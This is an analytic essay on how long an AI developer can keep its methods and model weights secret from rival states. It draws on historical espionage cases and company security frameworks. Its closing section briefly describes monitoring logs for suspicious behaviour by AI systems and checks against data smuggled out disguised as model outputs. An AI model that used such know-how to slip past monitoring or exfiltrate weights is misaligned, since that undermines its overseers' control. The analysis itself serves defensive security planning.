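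These are strong reasons to doubt that an American company can keep a method from other American companies for long, but weaker reasons to doubt that it can keep one from China. When a researcher moves between two companies in San Francisco, a domestic competitor gains the ideas, but China still has to get them from one of the two. The move does make that easier, because China then has two possible targets and can choose the one with weaker security. If five companies know a method and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing it to China in a given year, the chance that it stays secret from China all year is 59 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if only one company knows it. Good security at one developer therefore gives limited protection to methods that its domestic competitors also know.

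Companies have shown that they can close at least one route by which algorithmic secrets get out, publication. For about a decade, they recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. In February 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that top AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing altogether. A year later, Slashdot relayed a press report in which someone at Google DeepMind said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. The companies did this mostly to protect their commercial position, without a government order.

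The best argument that secrecy can work is Aschenbrenner's example, in Situational Awareness, of trading firms that apparently keep their short secrets well enough to go on making money. He also thinks an AI company can vet, separate and closely monitor the few people who need the details of a given breakthrough. But trading firms mainly guard against other firms, while a state intelligence service has more money, more patience and less reason to fear a lawsuit.

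Even perfect secrecy only delays rivals, who can rediscover a method, especially once a product has shown that the idea works. At RAND's average of a threefold gain from better methods each year, a rival whose methods are an extra four months out of date needs about 44 per cent more compute for the same result (3^(4/12) ≈ 1.44). If the rival is chasing a leader that has paused, that four-month delay gives the leader roughly one and a half to three more months, depending on how fast the rival can add chips. This is valuable in a pause of two to nine months, like the one in Greenblatt's Plan C. During a safety period of several years, rivals would find many of the same methods, and any one method would stop being secret long before the period ended.

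Secrecy can also make AI less safe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reinforcement learning from human feedback to illustrate the value of stealing a technique early. A rival that had obtained it before publication could have made every later model it built more useful and better aligned. Some of that would have helped a plan that aims to make other countries' AI safe too. A leader could try to share its safety methods and keep the rest secret, but this technique was both a safety method and a commercial breakthrough. The researchers call it highly contested whether broad improvements should spread or stay restricted.

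A small group can therefore sometimes keep detailed know-how about AI methods secret for a few months, but a general idea is almost impossible to keep secret once hundreds of people at several companies know it.

### Strong protection for weights, weak protection for methods

A developer with limited time and money may want to protect its weights well and accept some leakage of its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for this, giving the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its methods because it thinks rivals are more likely to go after the weights.

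How much of a lead survives that choice depends on how much of it comes from chips and how much from methods. Suppose the leader has 16 times as many chips as its rival, and its methods are a year ahead, which triples its effective compute. If the methods leak, the leader loses 28 per cent of its advantage, measured in doublings of effective compute (log 3 ÷ log 48). With four times as many chips it loses 44 per cent, and with equal chips it loses everything. Weak protection for methods is therefore tolerable for a leader whose rival is short of chips, as China is now, but very dangerous if export controls fail or China builds enough chips of its own.

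Stolen weights can also reveal some of a company's algorithmic secrets. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief usually learns little beyond the architecture, but he makes an exception for a model trained on the company's internal documents, because the thief could extract trade secrets by asking it questions.

Automated research would make that exception more important. An AI system that invents and tests training methods would have to know them, and the company might train it further on its own results. If so, fewer people would need to know each method, and spies would have fewer targets to recruit. But the weights would then contain part of the company's methods, so a thief who stole the weights could get both.

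## How the atomic bomb secret was lost

The best-documented attempt to keep a decisive technology from a rival state is the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It had compartments, background checks and isolated sites, like those in RAND's stricter security levels, and wartime powers that no company has. Soviet spies still got the design of the bomb. The Soviet Union did not test its own until 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test, so the case is also evidence of how much a stolen design helps.

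### The Manhattan Project's security

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the US Army, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He wanted each person to know only what the job required. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US National Counterintelligence Center, staff divided up the blueprints of the production plants so that each person saw as little as possible of the whole. They made suppliers build equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and spread orders for raw materials over several firms. Most workers did not know what their plant was making. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

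The Manhattan Project checked its employees' backgrounds and censored the mail at Los Alamos, the remote New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Project staff searched about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for leaks. In June 1943 the government asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or elements such as uranium and plutonium. Undercover agents took jobs in laboratories and plants, and surveillance squads posed as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers.

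The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites a declassified history that counted over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 suspected espionage cases. Most of the leaks came from carelessness or ignorance, but in 1943 investigators found that employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco through members of the Communist Party. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless jobs where it could watch them. In 1944 the bomb project dismissed another Berkeley scientist and several employees of its Chicago laboratory. The secrecy was first meant to stop Germany and Japan, which never placed a spy in the project.

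Groves put speed ahead of security when the two conflicted. In 1943 a counterintelligence officer warned that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist directing Los Alamos, might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves ordered Oppenheimer cleared anyway because he thought him essential to the project. Scientists were scarce, and the project weighed the risk each doubtful recruit posed against what they could contribute.

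The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because the people who held two halves of an important idea could not talk to each other. Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest critics, and no one can test his estimate. Groves believed compartments made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work. Los Alamos was partly an exception to the policy, because Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings there. He thought hard problems needed open discussion.

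### Who passed information to the Soviet Union

The secret leaked before most of this security existed. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) dates the first Soviet report of British and American interest in a bomb to September 1941, almost a year before the Army set up its part of the project. The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official. The secrecy itself also raised suspicion. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to warn Stalin after noticing that British and American papers on nuclear fission had suddenly become scarce.

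The table lists the main spies historians have identified inside the Manhattan Project. Most of it comes from the Department of Energy, and the entry for Oscar Seborer comes from The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

| Spy | Job | What he passed on | Began | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist, Los Alamos | British research, then detailed bomb designs | Late 1941 | Confessed in January 1950 |
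| Theodore Hall | Physicist, Los Alamos | Implosion and other design data | Autumn 1944 | FBI learned in the early 1950s, public in the 1990s |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist, Los Alamos | Information from his work on implosion | 1944 | Confessed in 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | Engineer, Los Alamos | Information on the bomb's design | 1944 | Public in 2019 |
| Allan Nunn May | Physicist, Canadian reactor project | What he had learned there and in Chicago | February 1945 | 1946 |
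| Bruno Pontecorvo | Physicist, Canadian reactor project | Atomic work in Canada | After 1943 | Defected in 1950 |

The most valuable secret was implosion, a method in which conventional explosives squeeze a piece of plutonium until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Fuchs supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its components and main dimensions. Hall, who was 19, gave less detail, but his material confirmed Fuchs's. That mattered because Lavrentii Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police and later the bomb project, suspected that the reports from the West were disinformation.

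The project's compartments gave no protection against the spies at Los Alamos, who were already inside the one that mattered most. Fuchs worked in the division that did the theory of the bomb, so the design was part of his job. Compartments did not keep the industrial processes secret either. In 1943 a source codenamed QUANTUM, who has never been identified, passed on information about gaseous diffusion, one of the ways of enriching uranium.

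Most of these spies volunteered, for ideological reasons rather than money, so Soviet intelligence didn't have to find them. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time, but none knew the other two were spying, so catching one would not necessarily have exposed the others. The Department of Energy thinks it "highly unlikely" that anyone could have kept spies out, given how many Americans sympathised with communism and how large the Soviet network already was. A rival without that ideological appeal would have to rely more on money, pressure or patriotism.

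### Discovery came after the Soviet test

The project's leaders thought they had kept the secret. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that an internal history written in 1944 claimed prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. Groves's security force listened to phone calls and read mail but caught no spy at Los Alamos, according to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015). The National Counterintelligence Center writes that agents learned of the spying there in the late summer of 1945. That date is hard to reconcile with the dates of the confessions, and with Wellerstein's statement that the Los Alamos spies went unnoticed for the first five years of the atomic age.

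Fuchs was exposed mostly through VENONA, an American effort to decrypt Soviet intelligence messages. He confessed about eight years after he began spying and five months after the Soviet test. By then he had moved to the British atomic programme and continued passing secrets. The FBI also learned about Hall from VENONA, but the government never charged him, because he admitted nothing under questioning and it did not want to reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages.

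Dean's assumption that a government would notice a stolen model within a month does not apply to secrets that insiders leak. A developer whose methods leaked this way could spend two years of its lead on safety work without knowing that a rival had already caught up.

### From a stolen design to a working bomb

For years the Soviet government made little use of what its spies sent. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, as the German army advanced on the city, and nobody acted on it. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, says the project's leaders were still asking for only 400 more people for its main laboratory in May 1945. After Hiroshima, Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director,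 to ask for whatever he liked. The public bombing did more to start a large Soviet programme than four years of secret reports.

The Americans also published an official history of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report, within a week of Hiroshima. Officials believed that a democratic public should know about such an important matter and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway. They also wanted to make clear what former staff could and could not discuss. The report left out important details, and spies supplied some of them. But Soviet engineers learned from it which methods of separating uranium the Americans had used and which problems they would have to solve.

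Thousands of engineers could read the Smyth Report, but Kurchatov had to hide the spies' reports from his own colleagues. He used the reports to suggest promising lines of research at meetings, and other physicists then did the work themselves. They were good enough to do so. In 1941, before the German invasion stopped their work, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion. British physicists had only just reached a similar conclusion.

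The Soviet Union's biggest problem was uranium, and in August 1945 it didn't know where it would get enough. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that a trust under Groves had gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known supply. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, against 50 per cent or more in the best ore the Americans had. Soviet scientists searching defeated Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951, according to official figures Holloway cites, the project employed over 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

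The first Soviet chain reaction was on 25 December 1946, and the Nuclear Museum dates the first satisfactory running of a plutonium production reactor to the autumn of 1948. Less than a year later, the Soviet Union tested a bomb almost identical to the American one of 1945. It therefore had the essentials of the design about four years before it had a bomb. Wellerstein writes that most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is in producing the material that explodes, and the Soviet engineers had to work out most of that for themselves.

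AI training methods are like the bomb's design, and chips are like the uranium. Stolen model weights are closer to stolen plutonium than to a stolen blueprint, because the developer has already done the expensive training.

### How much time espionage saved

The Department of Energy estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by "at least 12-18 months". *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article about Holloway's book of that name, reports that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. That would mean intelligence saved between 16 and 40 months.

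Together, these estimates suggest that the American lead would have lasted roughly five to seven and a half years without the spies, instead of four. Espionage therefore shortened the lead by between a fifth and a little under half.

Wellerstein thinks the time that espionage saved the Soviet project is quite difficult to quantify, because Soviet scientists redid all the work independently. Kurchatov, who knew better than anyone what he had received, wrote that espionage had let his project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem. Checking an answer usually takes less time than finding it, so espionage probably saved some time. But if the supply of plutonium set the date of the test, the sketch of the bomb probably saved less time than its fame suggests. Knowing which route to take may have saved more. According to The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov's strategy after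 Hiroshima was to follow the same path as the Manhattan Project.

### The lead that officials expected

American officials were counting on a much longer lead. These are some of their forecasts, and those of scientists who had worked on the project, with spans of years converted into dates:

| Forecaster | When | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955, at a peacetime pace |
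| Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Bethe and Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, the CIA repeated its forecast of a Soviet bomb in mid-1953. That would have given the United States a lead of eight years, twice what it got. Almost everyone predicted too late a date, and Gordin notes that people with more access to secret information tended to be further off. Groves doubted that a country in ruins could build a bomb, because he knew how hard the industrial work had been and how much of the world's uranium he controlled. He had not accounted for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice the rest of the economy and use forced labour.

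*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows how analysts discounted good evidence. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal, and the quantities implied that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of the metal a month. But the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys that had found too little ore there. They also used the American timetable as their guide, although the Soviet project had spies, captured German scientists and the certainty that a bomb would work.

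Gordin adds that none of the forecasts explicitly took account of Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, and that Groves, who knew the most about them, seems not to have considered them at all. A leader in AI that plans to use up its lead can make the same mistake, because its estimate of that lead will leave out any secrets it doesn't know it has lost.

Spies also showed the Soviet government that the American lead gave little military advantage at the time. Thanks to Fuchs, it knew that the United States had only a handful of bombs after the war, nine of them in 1946. That was far too few to seriously threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union, and Soviet negotiators took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe.

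### The hydrogen bomb

Espionage gave the Soviet Union much less help with the hydrogen bomb than with the atomic bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion by fusing light atoms. Fuchs passed on early American work on it, and Hall did the same after moving to the University of Chicago, according to the Nuclear Museum. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* reports that Soviet intelligence learned of possible plans for the "classical Super", the first American concept for the weapon.

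The classical Super turned out to be unworkable, and American physicists did not find a design that would work until 1951, after Fuchs's arrest. Holloway concludes that Soviet scientists developed their hydrogen bomb independently. They learned from the stolen material that the Americans were interested in such a weapon, but they could not learn from it that the design was wrong, because the Americans did not yet know this.

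## Other strategic secrets that states lost or kept

The Soviet bomb is only one case, and many of the spies who contributed to it acted out of sympathy for communism, which has since lost most of its appeal. Other secrets show more of what thieves take and how soon they can use it. A rival may learn a secret decades before it can build anything from it.

### Centrifuge designs from the Netherlands

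Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, went to work in 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriched uranium in gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at great speed to separate its lighter form from its heavier one. In 1974 Khan helped translate secret documents about an advanced centrifuge. Dutch officials became suspicious and his employer moved him to other work, but at the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with designs and a good idea of which firms made the parts. Pakistan bought many of the parts abroad and produced its first enriched uranium in 1978.

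Khan's network later sold the technology to other countries, including Iran and Libya. Iran bought drawings and parts in 1987 and announced in 2006 that it had enriched uranium in a working group of centrifuges. Sanctions and inspections slowed Iran, so a lack of engineering skill doesn't fully explain why this took 19 years. But Libya had money, designs and a willing supplier, and it still had no working plant when it gave up its programme in 2003, with many of the parts still in crates.

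### Submarines, codes and propellers

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967 and began selling the settings for the navy's cipher machines. The Soviet Union could use the settings almost at once to read naval messages. Walker recruited a friend, his brother and his son, and the ring lasted more than 17 years. The FBI caught him in 1985, only after his former wife reported him.

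The Soviet Union had more trouble with another of the ring's secrets. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), a study of why states struggle to copy modern weapons, reports that the ring passed on information about how to make American propellers, which made submarines much harder to hear. Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut these propellers. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought better machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, with Norwegian control systems, in breach of Western export rules. Soviet submarines became much quieter in that decade, though some of the improvement came before the machines arrived.

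Building a quiet submarine takes careful workmanship as well as a good design and good machines. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) reports that the United States found that an ultra-quiet design would still produce a noisy submarine if the shipyard was careless, and that Soviet shipyards apparently struggled with quality.

### Soviet copies of Western chips

The Soviet Union copied Western computer chips for decades, including Intel's 8080 processor, and the KGB had a department for collecting foreign technology. The copies worked, but chips were improving so fast that by the time a Soviet factory had mastered one, the West had often moved on to newer designs.

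The CIA concluded in 1985 that the Soviet Union had little prospect of reducing its dependence on Western technology without falling further behind. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a US Air Force officer's thesis, quotes the CIA's reasons, including weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, isolation from the West and excessive secrecy. Stealing technology saved the Soviet Union research money but left its industry better at imitating than at inventing.

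### Chinese collection on fighters and jet engines

Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and, according to Gilli and Gilli, accessed some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* cites research reporting that Chinese hackers also targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013. China recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace firms, and obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. Russia licensed China to build the Su-27 fighter and trained Chinese workers.

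The result was the J-20, a stealth fighter that China commissioned in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22 became operational. Both aircraft took about 20 years to develop. Gilli and Gilli thought the J-20 was still clearly worse than the F-22 and had features that made it easier to detect on radar. They say copying made it only 14 to 20 per cent cheaper, although it is 16 to 30 per cent cheaper at the prices they cite ($100 million to $120 million against $143 million).

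Engines were the hardest part. China spent about $22 billion developing a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015, and one exploded in a ground test in 2015. When China broke its agreement with Russia and built its own version of the Su-27, the Chinese engines at one point needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 hours for the Russian aircraft. In 2016 China bought 24 Su-35s, an upgraded version of the plane it had copied.

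The evidence in that study ends in early 2019. China has since fitted its own engines to the J-20 and built the aircraft in large numbers, so the difficulty of copying delayed China by many years but did not stop it.

### Why copying a weapon is slow

Gilli and Gilli compare China's development of the J-20 with Germany's effort to match British battleships. Britain commissioned the *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany, which had little more than a decade's experience of building warships, matched it within three to five years. The two fleets' gunnery was about equally accurate at Jutland in 1916, where 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets. China had much better access to its rival's secrets than Germany did, and much faster economic growth, yet it took far longer.

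They attribute the difference to complexity. A fighter of the 1930s had hundreds of parts, and one of the 2010s had about 300,000. If any two parts can interfere with each other, a thousand times as many parts means about a million times as many possible problems. To solve them, a country needs absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, machine tools and experienced people to use what others know. In 1914 a car maker could switch to aircraft engines. Today the skills are so specialised that the rest of a country's industry is little help.

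The other barrier is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from experience and cannot fully write down. The former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Even the original owner can lose it. When the US Navy refurbished its Trident warheads, it could not reproduce Fogbank, a material it had made in the 1980s, because the staff had left and few records remained. Recovering the process took about ten years. The Gillis put the cost at $69 million in one account and more than $90 million in another.

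Nor can one defector bring the knowledge along. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, and each knew a small part of it.

The comparison with the *Dreadnought* is the weakest part of the argument. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that the battleship mostly recombined existing technology, whereas stealth needed new research. It suggests precision-guided weapons as a fairer modern parallel, and China seems to have mastered those better than stealth. It also notes that the Gillis leave out export controls and other legal barriers. Some of the difference they attribute to complexity may therefore come from the kind of invention they chose or from these legal barriers.

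The wider record is also less reassuring than the two aircraft cases. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to a strategy of absorbing foreign technology, though it agrees that advanced systems are hard to copy. CNAS (2019) warned that China might match American technology, which the Soviet Union never did.

In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), a reply to a critic, the Gillis stress how little error a weapon allows. A 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine. This helps to explain why copying aircraft is slow, but it limits how far the theory applies to AI, because a company that copies a training method imperfectly still gets a usable, slightly worse model.

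The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) makes an exception for a thief who is "almost there" and faces only one or a few remaining problems. Stolen data help such a thief most. The Soviet Union was not that close when it stole plans of the Concorde airliner, because it lacked the metallurgy to use them. A country whose AI models trail by about seven months is probably close enough to fit the exception.

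### Secrets that held

Britain and its allies read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine from 1940 until the end of the war. Nearly 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the centre of the effort, yet Germany never found out, and the public did not learn of it until 1974. But the Soviet Union, then an ally, had ideological followers in Britain. One of them, John Cairncross, worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943 and passed deciphered messages to Moscow. He was probably also the first to tell Moscow about the atomic bomb.

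British public-key cryptography stayed secret much longer but benefited Britain much less. Ordinary encryption requires both sides to share a secret key in advance. In the early 1970s James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out how two people could communicate securely without doing so. GCHQ saw little immediate use for the idea and kept it secret until 1997. Academics in the United States independently developed equivalent methods and published them in 1976 and 1977, two to four years after Williamson and Cocks had found theirs.

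American stealth aircraft are the best example of a secret that gave a state a long lead. According to Westwick, the Pentagon raised the programme to its highest level of secrecy in 1976. It first acknowledged stealth in 1980, and it disclosed the F-117 in November 1988, five years after deploying it. Even Britain did not learn of the aircraft until late 1985.

The Soviet Union had known since 1975, from trade magazines, that the Americans were working on stealth, but it did not know how well stealth worked. Published estimates of how large the B-2 bomber appeared on radar ranged from five square metres to a millionth of a square metre, and the CIA partly welcomed the confusion. Alan Brown, one of Lockheed's designers, thought secrecy mattered because it kept an adversary from learning that somebody had solved a problem most engineers at the time considered not worth attempting.

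One of the key ideas behind American stealth aircraft came from the Soviet Union. The physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published a theory of how radar waves scatter, and American engineers read it in a US Air Force translation. The Soviet government could have used the theory but did not, which suggests that a rival may know a method without seeing its uses.

Brow estimates that the advantage lasted nearly 20 years, from about 1984 until Chinese and Russian air defences began to counter it around 2002. It lasted that long partly by luck, because the main rival, the Soviet Union, collapsed in 1991. Security added perhaps 15 per cent to the cost of the B-2 and separated its designers from the workers who had to build it. But Lockheed built its first prototype in 20 months, partly because few auditors knew it existed.

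### Leaks from the agencies that SL5 imitates

The SL5 Standard borrows from the rules that American intelligence agencies use for their own secrets, so the agencies' losses are relevant. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, copied a huge number of secret documents and gave many of them to journalists. From August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's hacking tools, and nobody has publicly established how it got them. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began to publish Vault 7, a collection of documents about the CIA's hacking tools that Joshua Schulte, a programmer at the agency, had taken about a year earlier.

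A stolen file that already works can be useful to a thief immediately. Four weeks after the Shadow Brokers released an NSA tool called EternalBlue, malicious software that included it, called WannaCry, disrupted British hospitals. The United States and Britain attributed WannaCry to North Korea.

The CIA's review of the Vault 7 theft estimated that Schulte might have taken as much as 34 terabytes of data. The agency did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks published the material. The review added that if a foreign state had taken the data and not published it, the CIA might still have been unaware of the loss.

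This case is stronger evidence about how agencies follow their rules than about the rules themselves. The system that held the tools did not monitor its users' activity, a measure that RAND's scale includes for developers well below SL5. Still, the organisations that lost these files had vetted staff and long experience of spies. Nevo, in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, says most US national security agencies have failed to prevent breaches.

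A reader who commented on Ladish and Heim's essay noted that even the NSA and CIA have not stopped every mole. He proposed that every change to a system should need approval from more people than the number of moles expected in the worst case. If 24 people have access and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy is 21 per cent, but the chance of at least two is only 2.4 per cent, which supports his proposal. Spies are not always independent, however, because one can recruit others, as Walker did.

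### The cases side by side

In this table, "years of exclusivity" means the time between the owner's first working version and a rival's, unless the entry says otherwise. The figures are approximate.

| Secret | How it leaked or held | Years of exclusivity | Could the rival use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought* battleship | Rivals knew the idea | 3 to 5 | Yes, Germany matched it |
| Reading Enigma | Held against Germany, leaked to the Soviet Union | 5 against Germany, 2 to 3 against the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union could use the messages |
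| URENCO centrifuges | Subcontractor's employee took designs | 3, from the theft to Pakistan's first enriched uranium | Pakistan could, Libya could not |
| US Navy cipher settings | Walker sold them for over 17 years | None for those he sold | Almost at once |
| Quiet submarines | Spies, then illegal purchases of machine tools | About 20 | Only with better machine tools |
| Western computer chips | Soviet collection and copying | A few for each chip | Yes, but the copies were out of date |
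| Public-key cryptography | Secret until 1997, rediscovered in 1976–77 | 2 to 4 | Yes, academics found it themselves |
| Stealth aircraft | Existence leaked, performance did not | 34, from the F-117 to the J-20 | Only after decades |
| F-22 fighter | Hackers gained access to designs | 12 | Partly |
| NSA tool EternalBlue | Shadow Brokers published it | Reportedly over 5 | Within four weeks |

A table like this can't be used to calculate a rate of theft, because the public learns of a kept secret only if its owner reveals it, as GCHQ did, and of a theft only if somebody discovers it. If a state had 100 secrets and the public record showed 30 thefts and 10 kept secrets, the state could have lost 50, with 20 thefts undiscovered and 40 kept secrets still hidden, or 90, with 60 thefts undiscovered.

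Some cases may also be in the wrong column. The public learned of Theodore Hall's spying at Los Alamos half a century after he began. Nevo notes that it isn't fully known what the SolarWinds intruders copied from the Pentagon and other agencies. Any secret that seems to have been kept may have leaked to an intelligence service without anyone finding out. The table also over-represents dramatic cases, since few historians write about stolen blueprints that turned out to be useless.

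### What makes a secret easy to lose

These cases suggest that the number of people who know a secret matters less than how much one person can carry out and whether a rival has something to offer that person. Thousands of people kept the Enigma secret from Germany, while Khan and Schulte each caused an enormous loss largely alone. Cairncross spied for the Soviet Union but would not have spied for Germany. A developer that estimates its insider threat from headcount alone leaves out what a rival could offer its staff.

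Walker could sell new cipher settings until he was caught, so each year added to the damage. Over time, other people can also discover a secret idea independently, even a difficult one, as they did with public-key cryptography within a few years.

A valuable secret attracts spies only if a rival recognises its value. The Soviet Union let Ufimtsev publish the theory that later helped American engineers design stealth aircraft, and Stalin largely neglected intelligence reports on the atomic bomb until Hiroshima. AI developers can't count on this kind of neglect, because they announce their results, publish test scores and sell access to their models.

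Whether a stolen secret takes skill to use has little effect on the chance of theft, since spies obtained both kinds, but it has a very large effect on what the thief can do with it. Cipher settings and EternalBlue worked almost immediately. Centrifuge designs worked for a country with good engineers and access to suppliers. Fighter designs saved China some money and mistakes, but it still had to learn to build the aircraft.

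Brow ranks secrecy below strategy and politics and concludes that it lengthens an advantage only slightly. He bases this on three cases, though his own account of stealth credits secrecy with guaranteeing the advantage until the Gulf War in 1991. He is also thinking in decades. An extension of a few months is slight on that scale, but it could cover most of the pause for a developer that plans to stop for six months.

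### Which of these cases resemble AI

Model weights are most like EternalBlue, because the thief gets a finished product. A model may have far more parameters than a fighter jet has parts, but copying the file reproduces every one exactly, so complexity doesn't protect weights as it protects an aircraft. The thief doesn't need much of the developers' tacit knowledge either, because training has already put their skill to use.

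The size of a model's file protects it less than it seems to. Chinese hackers reached 50 terabytes of data on American military systems, five times the size assumed earlier for a model, and Schulte may have taken more than 30 terabytes. Neither owner strictly limited how fast data could leave, which is the measure RAND's higher security levels rely on. The Gillis' shorter article spreads the 50 terabytes over 15 years, so the data may have left slowly.

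A thief who steals weights needs chips to run them, much as the Soviet Union needed milling machines. Export rules kept those machines from the Soviet Union for some years, until companies in two allied countries broke the rules. Protecting weights therefore includes enforcing chip controls.

An algorithmic secret that is just a short training trick is like public-key cryptography, in that outsiders can discover it independently. A complete training pipeline is more like a jet engine, because it depends on many small choices that people learned by trial and error and never wrote down. A rival that stole the code would still have to work out why each choice was made.

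The barrier is probably lower for an AI pipeline than for an engine. In Gilli and Gilli's account, copying was easy a century ago because the skills needed for bicycles and sewing machines also served for cars. AI developers around the world similarly use much of the same software and publicly known methods, and Chinese companies already train models close to the frontier. These companies have most of the absorptive capacity that Libya lacked, so a stolen pipeline would mainly fill gaps in their own.

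Automated research could further weaken the protection that tacit knowledge provides. This knowledge is hard to steal when it is spread across thousands of experienced people, but if AI systems do most of the research, much of it may end up in model weights that a spy can copy.

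## The protection that published plans assume

A plan that depends on a lead needs to specify which spies it must withstand and how strong its defences must be. The most detailed promises are in the companies' safety frameworks, which list the abilities each developer considers dangerous and the precautions it will take when a model acquires them.

### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

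Anthropic's framework began in 2023 as a commitment about its own conduct. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The newest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations by itself, arguing that if one careful company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

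For automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. It thinks this would likely mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It recommends the same level for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For models that only help people with basic training produce known weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft.

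Anthropic's plan for automated research does not specify a security level. The company promises "moonshot" research into unconventional ways of protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It also promises to log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems.

Anthropic describes the moonshot projects in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. For one project, it reported in October 2026 that it had prototyped its main research work under extreme security, though without matching physical security, mostly to measure how much productivity it would lose. The other project checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which could make it harder to smuggle out data disguised as answers.

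Anthropic's firmest promise is to maintain or improve its current protections, called ASL-3. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers ASL-3 security must stop. It reasoned that a weapons catastrophe was more likely to come from many users getting round a model's safeguards than from the few employees able to steal the model. That reasoning is sensible for weapons but not for protecting a lead over rival states, because a single employee spying for one of them, as Klaus Fuchs did for the Soviet Union, could end that lead.

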